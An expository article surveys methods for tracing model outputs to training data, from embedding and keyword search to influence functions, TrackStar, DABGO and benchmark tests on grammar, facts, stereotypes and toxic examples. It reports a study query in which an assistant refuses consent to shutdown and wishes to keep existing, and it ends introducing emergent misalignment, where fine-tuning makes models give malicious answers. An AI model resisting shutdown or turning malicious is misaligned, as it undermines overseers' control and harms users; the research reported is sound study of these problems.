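A search for the sentence about sons and daughters could now find the forum post, although the two have hardly a word in common.

The slides for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* rule out this approach for trillions of tokens as too expensive. Storage alone would not be prohibitive. With 1,024 numbers per embedding, as in the code study, one embedding for each of the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data would take about 13 terabytes. But the average document has nearly 1,500 tokens, so one offensive sentence would barely change its embedding. An embedding for every 100 tokens would take about 190 terabytes, and a neural network would have to process the whole corpus to produce the embeddings.

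In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested searches by meaning on a much smaller scale. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that do not exist, then further trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles. A model that correctly answers a question about the articles almost certainly learned the answer from them. The collection also included paraphrases, which counted as correct sources, and look-alikes, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer.

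The table shows how often a correct source was among the top ten results, averaged over the nine models. The first column of results is for the best of eleven existing methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question.

| Type of question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
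| With irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| With many words swapped | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

SteerFuse combines an embedding search with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal activity as it processes each document. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with their sources and reject documents that are merely similar. It was trained on articles whose sources were known, but nobody has that information for a real training corpus.

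Two of the eleven existing methods measured word overlap and found a correct source at most 0.1% of the time for the two largest models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared whole texts, though, and an answer of a few words overlaps little with any article. Li and colleagues did not test a search for exact phrases. Short answers were also hard to trace with embeddings. For Llama 3.1 8B, one embedding method found the source of 33.3% of the answers to plain questions when given both question and answer, but only 4.3% when given the answer alone.

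A search counts as a success even if it returns one true source and nine look-alikes, so the user still has to work out which document is the source. The same problem would affect a search for the source of a stereotype. An essay that rejects the idea that women cannot be engineers may have a similar embedding to a post that defends it, because both are on the same topic. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the output.

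Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative AI Through Search-Based Data Influence Analysis*, tried to test whether training images cause a model to produce similar ones. They trained a small image generator on about 44,000 fashion photos, found the photos most similar to its output, and retrained it without them. The new images were slightly less similar to a reference image, with average similarity falling from 0.553 to 0.518 in one run. But they did not compare this with removing other photos, so the drop could be the result of retraining alone. They acknowledge that similarity does not always mean influence, and plan to make that comparison.

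### Which outputs a search can explain

Exact search works best for output with distinctive wording. It can find the source of a quotation, show which websites use a slogan, or reveal that an invented statistic was already in the corpus. A search for a slur may return thousands of documents and so cannot single out one source, but it shows a developer what a filter would remove. (It can also bring up personal data.)

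Much biased output has no distinctive wording. "The engineer put down his pen" is an ordinary sentence, and a preference for "his" becomes visible only across many like it. Suppose that the corpus has three million sentences with "his" about engineers and one million with "her". OLMoTrace would probably discard the phrase as too common. If it kept the phrase, it would show at most ten documents, chosen at random, and deleting one sentence with "his" from each would lower the share of "his" from 75% to 74.99994%. Embedding search would have the same problem, because no short list of documents can account for an association that comes from all four million sentences together.

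## Estimating the influence of training examples with gradients

Even when a model's preference for "his" over "her" comes from millions of sentences, a formula called an influence function can estimate how that preference would change if the model had trained without a particular one. It makes this estimate from the finished model, without training a second one.

### Deriving the formula

The formula uses three quantities. The loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. If a parameter's slope is 3, raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. The Hessian describes curvature, which is how much each slope changes when each parameter changes. It is a table with one row and one column for every parameter.

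Let θ stand for all the parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. Training on n examples looks for the θ that minimises the average loss:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

At the minimum, θ*, the gradient of J is zero, because otherwise a small step would reduce the loss further. Removing z takes L(z, θ)/n out of the average, and the minimum moves by some amount δ to a point where the remaining gradient is zero:

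$$\nabla J(\theta^*+\delta) - \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z, \theta^*+\delta) = 0.$$

If δ is small, the first term is approximately Hδ, since the gradient of J was zero at θ* and the Hessian H gives its rate of change. The second term is already small, so its value at θ* is close enough. Solving for δ gives

$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Let f be the behaviour to explain, for instance the log-probability of "his" minus that of "her". It can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, including a measure of how strongly some concept is active inside the network. Multiplying the gradient of f by δ gives the expected change in f:

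$$f(\theta^*+\delta) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The query gradient, ∇f, describes which parameter changes would affect the behaviour. The training gradient, ∇L, describes how the example z affected the parameters. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for the other examples, which constrain some parameters more tightly than others. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

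A small example has five training sentences about engineers, four with "his" (coded as 1) and one with "her" (coded as 0). A model with a single parameter θ predicts the same number for every sentence, and its loss on a sentence x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 0.8. For the sentence with "her", the gradient is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing this sentence will raise θ by 0.8/5 = 0.16. The mean of the other four is 1, so the true rise is 0.2. The estimate is too low because it uses the curvature from all five sentences, and removing the sentence removes one fifth of that curvature. With a million such sentences, the estimate would be off by only about one part in a million.

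For each sentence with "his", the predicted change is −0.04, so the five predictions add up to zero. This happens at any true minimum, because the training gradients add up to zero there. Influence scores are therefore not shares of responsibility that add up to 100%.

### Tracing gender bias in word embeddings

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan et al., 2019) introduced the problem of tracing a model's bias to individual documents. It studied GloVe, an algorithm that counts how often words occur near each other and learns an embedding for each word from these counts.

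To measure gender bias, they used eight science words (such as "physics"), eight arts words (such as "poetry"), eight male words and eight female words. For each science or arts word c, they calculated how much closer it was to the male words than to the female ones, using cosine similarity:

$$g(c) = \underset{a \in \text{male}}{\text{mean}} \cos(c, a) - \underset{b \in \text{female}}{\text{mean}} \cos(c, b).$$

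The bias is the average g of the science words minus the average g of the arts words, divided by the standard deviation of g over all sixteen words. A positive value means that the science words are closer to the male words than the arts words are. The average bias was 0.96 for embeddings trained on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1.14 for embeddings trained on about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

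The full Hessian for the *Times* embeddings would have had about 86 million rows and as many columns. Brunet and colleagues avoided this by treating all parameters except the word embeddings as fixed. The Hessian then splits into a separate 200-by-200 table for each word, and they needed these tables only for the words in the bias measure. With the other parameters fixed, the loss for each word is also a weighted sum of squares, much like the loss in the five-sentence example, so the formula suits this model unusually well.

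They checked the estimates by removing groups of documents, because the effect of a typical single document is much smaller than the random differences between training runs. Each group contained 10 to 1,000 Wikipedia articles or 100 to 10,000 *Times* articles, and they trained five new embeddings without each group. They did the same for a second measure, which compares musical instruments and weapons by their closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words. For each combination of corpus and measure, the squared correlation between predicted and actual bias was at least 0.985. Of the 40 groups that the formula had identified as influential, 38 changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random groups.

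Brunet and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which calculated how removing each document would change the bias in the corpus's PMI values, with negative values set to zero. The table compares how the gender measure changed after they removed the Wikipedia articles that each method ranked as contributing most to the bias.

| Articles removed | Chosen by PMI | Chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
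| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A drop of more than 100% means the bias reversed direction. Removing 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07% of the total, was enough to reverse it. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe also reduced the bias in word2vec, a different algorithm, from 1.35 to 0.11.

It is easy to see why most of the influential *Times* articles affected the bias. For example, obituaries of male astronomers increased it, and the article "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words used to measure the bias, so a search for those words next to "he" or "she" would have missed these articles.

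However, the reversal with so few articles has a less encouraging explanation. Many influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their groups. A few articles can shift a rare word's embedding a lot, and the measure gives that word as much weight as a common one. The method therefore found the articles that this particular score depended on, and other measures of the bias may depend less on them. A second gender measure did move in the expected direction after the removals, but it used the same words.

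### Why large models need approximations

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would contain 64 quintillion numbers. No computer could store a matrix that large, let alone invert it. The training gradients are also an obstacle because each contains one number per parameter. Computing them for an entire corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining, and storing them for a few hundred million passages would take millions of terabytes.

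The approximation that needs the least computation leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. One training step on z, with step size η, changes the parameters by −η∇L(z) and so changes f by about −η∇f · ∇L(z). A large dot product, positive or negative, means that the example and the behaviour depend on the same parameters. TracIn, an early version of this method, adds up these products over several checkpoints.

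Leaving out the Hessian can change which examples rank highest. Suppose a model has one parameter for general grammar, with curvature 100, and one for the gender of engineers, with curvature 1. The query gradient is (10, 1). A training sentence with gradient (10, 0) has a dot product of 100 with the query gradient, and a sentence with gradient (0, 5) has a dot product of 5. Dividing each component by its curvature changes these scores to 1 and 5. The second sentence now ranks higher because many other sentences constrain the grammar parameter, so removing the first would hardly change it.

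Another way to reduce computation is to compress the gradients. Multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix, with far fewer rows than the gradient has entries, produces a much shorter vector. Dot products between these vectors are close to those between the full gradients. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the Hessian with a much smaller matrix calculated from the compressed training gradients. It also approximates the network's output as a linear function of its parameters and averages the scores over several trained models.

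EK-FAC keeps more of the curvature by factoring the Hessian. It first ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for a single token is a product of two lists, the signals entering the layer and the error signals at its output. If the two are statistically independent, the layer's curvature can be computed from one table for the inputs and one for the errors. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million parameters, so its part of the Hessian would have 256 trillion entries, while the two tables have 32 million between them. These steps make up the older K-FAC method. The "E" stands for a correction that measures the actual curvature along each direction the two tables define, which requires another pass over the data.

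### Large language models

Researchers at Anthropic were the first to apply influence functions to language models with billions of parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most of the study, they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each (about 5 billion tokens), a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They computed each passage's gradient once and compared it with dozens of queries at the same time. They also tried selecting the 10,000 passages with the greatest word overlap with a query, which takes less compute but can miss paraphrases.

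One query was an assistant's answer that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" but were about unrelated subjects, including the Anglican church in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the crew of a spaceship prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind. Grosse and colleagues found for other queries too that influence in larger models depended more on themes and less on shared words, sometimes when the query and the passage were in different languages.

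Influence was uneven but spread across many passages. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For each of the eight queries whose scores the researchers plotted for the largest model, an extra copy of the most influential passage would have multiplied the answer's probability by less than 2.7. The researchers concluded that the models had learned these answers from many examples together. If models learn stereotypes the same way, deleting the ten most influential passages would not remove a stereotype.

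Word order mattered a surprising amount. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. This implies that "the engineer and his tools" could influence the word after "The engineer put down", but "his career as an engineer" would have little effect, even though a count of how often "engineer" and "his" occur together would treat the two phrases alike.

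The study covered only pretraining, so its results can suggest how the model became able to give an answer, but not why post-training made that answer more likely. It also included only some of the network's layers, though these hold most of the parameters.

A year later, researchers mostly at Google DeepMind searched a whole pretraining corpus. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a web corpus with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, a reduction of about 120,000 times for the largest model. The compressed gradients still take 87 terabytes, but they can be reused for every later query.

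TrackStar also corrects the gradients in three ways. It divides each part of the gradient by its typical size, so that a few large components do not dominate. It reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as those for the wording of the question. It scales all gradients to the same length, because long or repetitive passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highly for every query.

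Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They used the mean reciprocal rank to measure how high each method ranked a passage that states the fact. They also gave the finished model one more training step, separately for each of the top ten retrieved passages, and averaged how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Rank of a passage stating the fact | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
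|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko (embeddings) | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Gradients scaled to equal length | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |

Word matching was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the passages with the most influence are often not those that contain the fact. However, the second measure favours gradient methods, because the effect of one small training step depends mainly on the match between two gradients, which these methods calculate. The measure also does not show what would have happened if the model had never been trained on the passage.

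The 8-billion-parameter model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may guess from associations between names and nationalities when it has no information about a person. Such associations could also produce stereotypes.

Later work has reduced the storage further. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores each compressed gradient as a product of smaller factors, which takes up to 20 times less space than an earlier method. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this format with 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. LoRIF works on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the largest collection in its tests had 3.8 million examples, about 1% of the number of passages in C4.

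### Influence at each step of making an image

In a diffusion model, different training images can matter at different steps of noise removal. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) therefore calculated influence separately for each step. At a given step, they estimated what the finished picture would look like, added noise to this estimate and measured how well the model could remove that noise. They used the gradient of this measurement as the query gradient and did the rest of the calculation with TRAK. Because the training loss also depends on random noise, they averaged it over several draws of noise before calculating the training gradients.

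In one example, a model turned noise into a picture of a horse over 1,000 steps, counted down to zero. The researchers stopped at various steps, let the model finish the picture many times from there, and used a classifier to count the horses. The share of horses rose sharply between steps 650 and 500. Around step 575, the training images that pushed the model towards the final picture began to show horses. After about step 500, the images that pushed it away from the final picture showed horses too. By then the picture was almost certain to be a horse, so these images could only change details such as its colour.

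Georgiev and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. For each of 50 generated pictures per dataset, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 most influential training images, trained a new model and used it for generation steps 400 to 300. They then measured how much the range of generated pictures changed, subtracting the change caused by retraining on the full dataset. Removing the most influential images changed the range more than removing the most similar ones, as judged by CLIP or by pixels. However, the models were small, one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and the other on MS COCO, a set of captioned photos.

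*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) replaces TRAK's Hessian approximation with K-FAC and EK-FAC, and reports better results than earlier methods, including in retraining tests.

For bias, one could use the same approach to find the steps at which the apparent gender of a generated engineer becomes fixed, and the training images that matter at those steps. The behaviour f would have to be something like the average gender score over many starting points, rather than a property of one picture.

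### Working backwards from the output

All these methods need a gradient for every training example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how training on the output affects the model's loss on each example, rather than estimating how each example affects the output. Exchanging the gradients of the example and the output in the influence formula gives the same result, which is a reason to expect the reversed test to work.

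Their method, DABGO, starts with two copies of the model. Ten training steps make the output more likely in one copy, and ten steps in the opposite direction make it less likely in the other. A rough estimate of curvature limits changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the corpus. DABGO then computes the loss on every training example under both copies and ranks the examples by the difference:

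$$I(x) = \left|\,L(x,\theta_{\text{more likely}}) - L(x,\theta_{\text{less likely}})\,\right|.$$

Because the score is an absolute value, it does not show whether an example made the output more or less likely. Like an embedding search, DABGO may therefore rank an essay opposing a stereotype as highly as a post repeating it.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small language models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of old books. They gave each model one extra training step on the ten passages each method ranked highest, then measured how much the probability of the output changed, in either direction. For Wikipedia, the average change was 78% with DABGO, 57% with BM25 and 9% with TrackStar, which did no better than random passages. For the books, it was 355% with DABGO and 216% with the best alternative, Gecko. TrackStar's poor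 result may not carry over to larger models, and the researchers left out its adjustment for gradient directions that the queries share.

For each of four outputs, they also retrained the book model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages. Removing the passages DABGO ranked highest raised the loss on the output more than removing those chosen by any other method, though four outputs are too few to establish a general advantage. DABGO also requires a lot of computation. It needs two passes over the entire corpus for every new output, because its two copies of the model are specific to that output, whereas TrackStar can reuse its stored gradients.

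### Assumptions that neural networks violate

The derivation assumes that training reaches a minimum of J. Developers usually stop training large models before that point, because further training is expensive and can make a model fit its training examples too closely. The gradient of J is then not zero, so the derivation no longer holds.

The formula also needs the Hessian to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. But the loss of a neural network is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*. In a flat direction, the formula would divide by a curvature of zero, and in a direction that curves downwards, the estimate has the wrong sign. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers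 but often wrong for deep ones.

The usual remedy replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and adds a small positive number to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the result approximates a small adjustment to the finished model that changes the weight of one example while keeping the parameters, and the model's outputs on the other examples, close to what they were. A model trained without the example from the start could have developed quite differently.

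This limits what the accuracy check in the Anthropic study can show. Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with such adjustments rather than with models retrained from scratch, and found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as a much slower standard method. They left open how well the adjustments reflect what happens in training.

The formula also treats the trained model as the only possible result of its data, but the result depends on the random seed too, as it did in the ten Pythia runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) notes that one example in a large training set has so little effect that both the estimate and the result of actual retraining are noisy. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the data affect the whole range of models that different seeds would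 produce. Its framework yields influence functions without assuming that the loss curves upwards everywhere, which gives the formula some theoretical support in neural networks.

Averaging over several trained models reduces this noise. Brunet and colleagues averaged their estimates over ten embeddings, and Georgiev and colleagues used up to 100 saved models. A large language model usually has only one pretraining run, so some of the documents with the highest scores may rank there because of that run's random seed.

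## Whether influence scores find the right documents

Grosse and colleagues had nothing to check their influence function's ranking against, because they did not know which passages the model had really learned its answers from. The passages that an influence function ranks highest often look convincing, as the scene with the spaceship's computer does for the answer about being shut down, but among ten million passages, some will resemble almost any answer.

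For a fair test, researchers need a behaviour that a model demonstrably learned from a known set of documents. They can then count how many of those documents rank at the top by influence score.

### Grammar and facts with known sources

Sindlinger and colleagues ran such a test in November 2026. They chose a property of sentences, such as containing "himself" or "herself", and removed every sentence they detected it in. They trained one model on the full corpus and another, with the same initial parameters, on the remaining sentences. They then gave both models pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and kept the pairs where only the model trained on the full corpus preferred the correct sentence. The removed sentences had presumably made the difference for these pairs. Finally, they calculated influence scores for a sample of about five million training sentences and counted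 how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had 125 million or 356 million parameters and learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical:

- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself")
- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- question order ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
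- words that need a negative or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore")

The researchers also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed sentences that named both places from a corpus of openly licensed text and from Wikipedia. For less common names, they also removed sentences that named only one.

### Subtracting a counter-example

A training sentence about an injured boy may raise the probability of "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" about equally. It would then have a high influence score for the correct sentence without having taught the model any grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore subtracted the influence on the incorrect sentence:

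$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^{+}) - I(z, s^{-}),$$

where z is the training sentence, s⁺ the correct test sentence and s⁻ the incorrect one. Suppose that the sentence about an injured boy scores 0.30 for "himself" and 0.29 for "herself", while "The king blamed himself" scores 0.12 and 0.02. The injured boy ranks higher by influence on the correct sentence alone, but the king ranks higher by the contrast, at 0.10 against 0.01. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the contrast found far more of the right sentences than the ordinary score did.

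This contrast would suit tests like CrowS-Pairs, whose paired sentences also differ in only a few words. Influence related to the shared topic, such as astrophysics, would largely cancel out. The remaining influence would identify documents that make the model favour the male astrophysicist or the female one. Someone with only one biased output can often write the counterpart by changing the group word. But neither sentence in a stereotype pair is an error, so documents with large negative contrasts, which support the counterpart, would matter as much as those with large positive ones.

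### How many of the right sentences the scores found

The table gives the results for the 5.6-billion-token corpus. Accuracy is the share of all test pairs on which a model preferred the correct sentence, and guessing would give 50%. The other columns show the share of the top ten training sentences that had the property, for plain gradient similarity and two methods that also approximate curvature.

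| Property | Accuracy with → without its sentences | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% → 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words like "anymore" | 86.0% → 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question order | 58.7% → 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% → 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best figures were 35% with the openly licensed corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. Random picks would score close to zero, since very few of the five million sentences mention both halves of a given fact. The influence scores therefore do better than chance, but most of the top ten sentences for a fact did not state it or even mention both halves.

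BM25, the keyword search, found the right sentences for reflexives 100% of the time, but this is weak evidence for the method because the researchers had identified those sentences by searching for the reflexive words. BM25 did as well as the best influence method on question order and worse on everything else. For facts, the paired sentences differ only in the answer, so after the subtraction BM25 searched for any mention of, say, France. A keyword search with stereotype pairs would have the same problem and return any document with the word "male".

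Some of the figures may understate how well the scores work. Sindlinger and colleagues checked their filter for question order by hand and found that it caught only 62% of the genuine examples. Even a method that returned ten genuine examples would therefore score about 62%, so K-FAC's 50.4% looks fairly good.

Other details are less favourable. On Wikipedia, only the full model recalled 261 of the facts, and only the filtered model recalled another 158. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing names such as Warsaw made the filtered model less likely to give them as wrong answers to other questions. But they trained each model only once, and if chance accounts for many of the 158, it probably accounts for many of the 261 too. We could not then conclude that the full model learned those facts from the removed sentences. For reflexives and question order, the scores were only slightly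 better at finding the right sentences when the model had learned a pair from them than when it had not. One would expect a larger gap if the scores measured what the model had learned and not just resemblance.

The sentences that lacked the property were often still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself", because both link "boy" to a masculine word. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) offers some support. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing such influential but indirect sentences lowered grammatical accuracy more than removing random ones.

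For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the ten documents K-FAC ranked highest mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. If stereotypes behave like facts, a search for the source of "Italians are lazy" would mostly return sentences about only Italy or only laziness.

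Larger models may not solve the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 by influence score in only 30% to 55% of cases.

### Finding toxic training examples

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested attribution on the practical task of finding unsafe examples in the data for a later stage of training. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and trained three models on the mixture. They ranked the training examples by their influence on 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. In a harder version, they added safe refusals of harmful requests to the training data.

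The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples rank above all the others. A random order would score less than 0.01. The table shows averages over three sets of unsafe examples for two Llama models. LESS is a gradient method that also adjusts for how the training algorithm scales its steps.

| Method | 1B | 1B, refusals added | 8B | 8B, refusals added |
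|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | – | – |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |

WildGuard classifies each example as safe or unsafe from its text, so its scores do not depend on the model under study. WildGuard did well, but OpenAI's moderation service, also a classifier, scored below 0.27. Comparing the model's internal states for two texts does not estimate influence either, but it beat every gradient method in the table. Adding refusals sharply lowered all the attribution scores. An answer that explains how to deny a genocide and one that refuses to help have opposite effects but similar topics and style.

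Another result matters more for tracing, which has to start with the harmful output the model itself wrote. The queries in the table used answers supplied with the datasets. When Jiao and colleagues replaced them with unsafe answers written by the smaller Pythia model, LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, no better than a random order. They attribute this to noise in the gradients of such answers.

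LESS looked better when the researchers removed the top 30 examples and trained again. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of answers with the worst safety rating was lower after removals chosen by LESS than after removals chosen by WildGuard. LESS may find the examples that do the most damage, even if it finds fewer unsafe ones. But for the 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset, removing 30 examples chosen by LESS lowered the share from 40.7% to 22.7%, while removing all 97 unsafe examples lowered it only to 32.0%. Either some of those 30 were harmless-looking examples that made the model less safe, or the results can vary by about ten points by chance. The averages cover five rounds of answers, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

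Attribution did better at tracing false facts. Jiao and colleagues changed names in some of the training examples, for instance from Microsoft to Google, and looked for the source when a model repeated the error. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, gradient similarity placed 58% of the supporting examples in its top 50, against 24% for BM25 and 55% for internal states. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses only invented facts, so the documents stating a fact are its only possible source. In its tests, redundant and distracting documents made attribution less accurate. This is discouraging for tracing stereotypes, which a corpus may repeat millions of times.

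### Different methods give different answers

The choice of method might matter less if several methods ranked the same documents highest. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. The researchers fine-tuned each model on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents from each dataset with every method.

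The rankings from gradient methods and embedding methods had almost no correlation. Even within the gradient family, rankings that used an approximate Hessian had little correlation with those from plain gradient similarity. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier comparison, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family, and between families it exceeded 65% only for shared words and embeddings. These patterns were similar across models.

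Low agreement does not show which method, if any, is right. Most of 1,000 random documents probably have little to do with a given query, so their order may be mostly noise. But a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking showed a similar pattern.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a desired claim and ignore negative results from the others. For example, if a chatbot insults a religious group, its developer might rather blame web forums than the example answers its own staff wrote. With twelve methods available, the developer has a fair chance of finding one that ranks the forums first. Naming the method before looking at the results, or reporting results from one method in each family, would make this harder.

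### Attribution as a source of explanations

If the aim is only to filter toxic text, a good classifier takes less compute and, in these tests, is more accurate. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the distinctive value of attribution is explanation. A ranking of documents applies only to the model it came from, but if researchers can work out what the top documents have in common, they can test that property on other data and build a filter around it.

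Matlin and colleagues' main example is a study by Coalson and colleagues of toxic output from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Toxic passages scored high, but so did common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries, much like the contrast score, and scored tokens instead of whole documents. Penalising about 2% of the tokens during training cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Matlin and colleagues note that this doesn't show whether the method would beat a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute for calculating influence is counted.

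They report no new experiments, and they say they would be proved wrong if filters derived from attribution failed to beat simpler filters on new data using the same total computation. They also accept that a readable pattern in the top documents provides only a hypothesis about what the model learned.

The tests support this modest version of the defence, but little more. Influence scores favour relevant documents on average, and they can suggest sources that a keyword search would miss. But a pattern in the top documents may come from the method. For example, someone who read the list containing "Buenos Aires, October 23." might conclude that models learn geography from newspaper datelines, but such fragments were there because of how the gradients were scaled. A method from another family might well suggest a different explanation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several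 studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the results of changing the data. An explanation drawn from influence scores therefore needs a separate experiment before anyone relies on it.

### The missing test for stereotypes

None of these tests isolates a social stereotype. The unsafe examples in *DATE-LM* are mostly harmful requests. Brunet and colleagues did trace a gender bias and check the result by retraining, but they studied word embeddings, for which the formula works unusually well.

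Such a test would be hard to build with a real stereotype. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that a filter can find and that a model plausibly learns from specific sentences, but their filters still removed only part of the models' factual knowledge. No filter could find every sentence that contributes to the idea that engineers are men, because some sentences contribute only indirectly.

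Influence scores would be easier to test on an invented stereotype than on a real one. Researchers could add a few thousand documents that describe an imaginary nationality as lazy, train one model with them and one without, and check whether the scores identify the added documents. Success would not prove that the scores work for real stereotypes, which models learn from far more text, and often from text that never states them.

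## Tracing harmful advice and hostile personas to training data

Fine-tuning a model (giving it a short extra round of training) can cause harmful output that doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on bad answers about one subject may also start giving malicious answers about others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Because the researchers chose the fine-tuning data, they know it caused the change. They can then ask which examples mattered most, and what the model had learned earlier that made the change possible.

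### Bad answers on one subject, malicious answers on others

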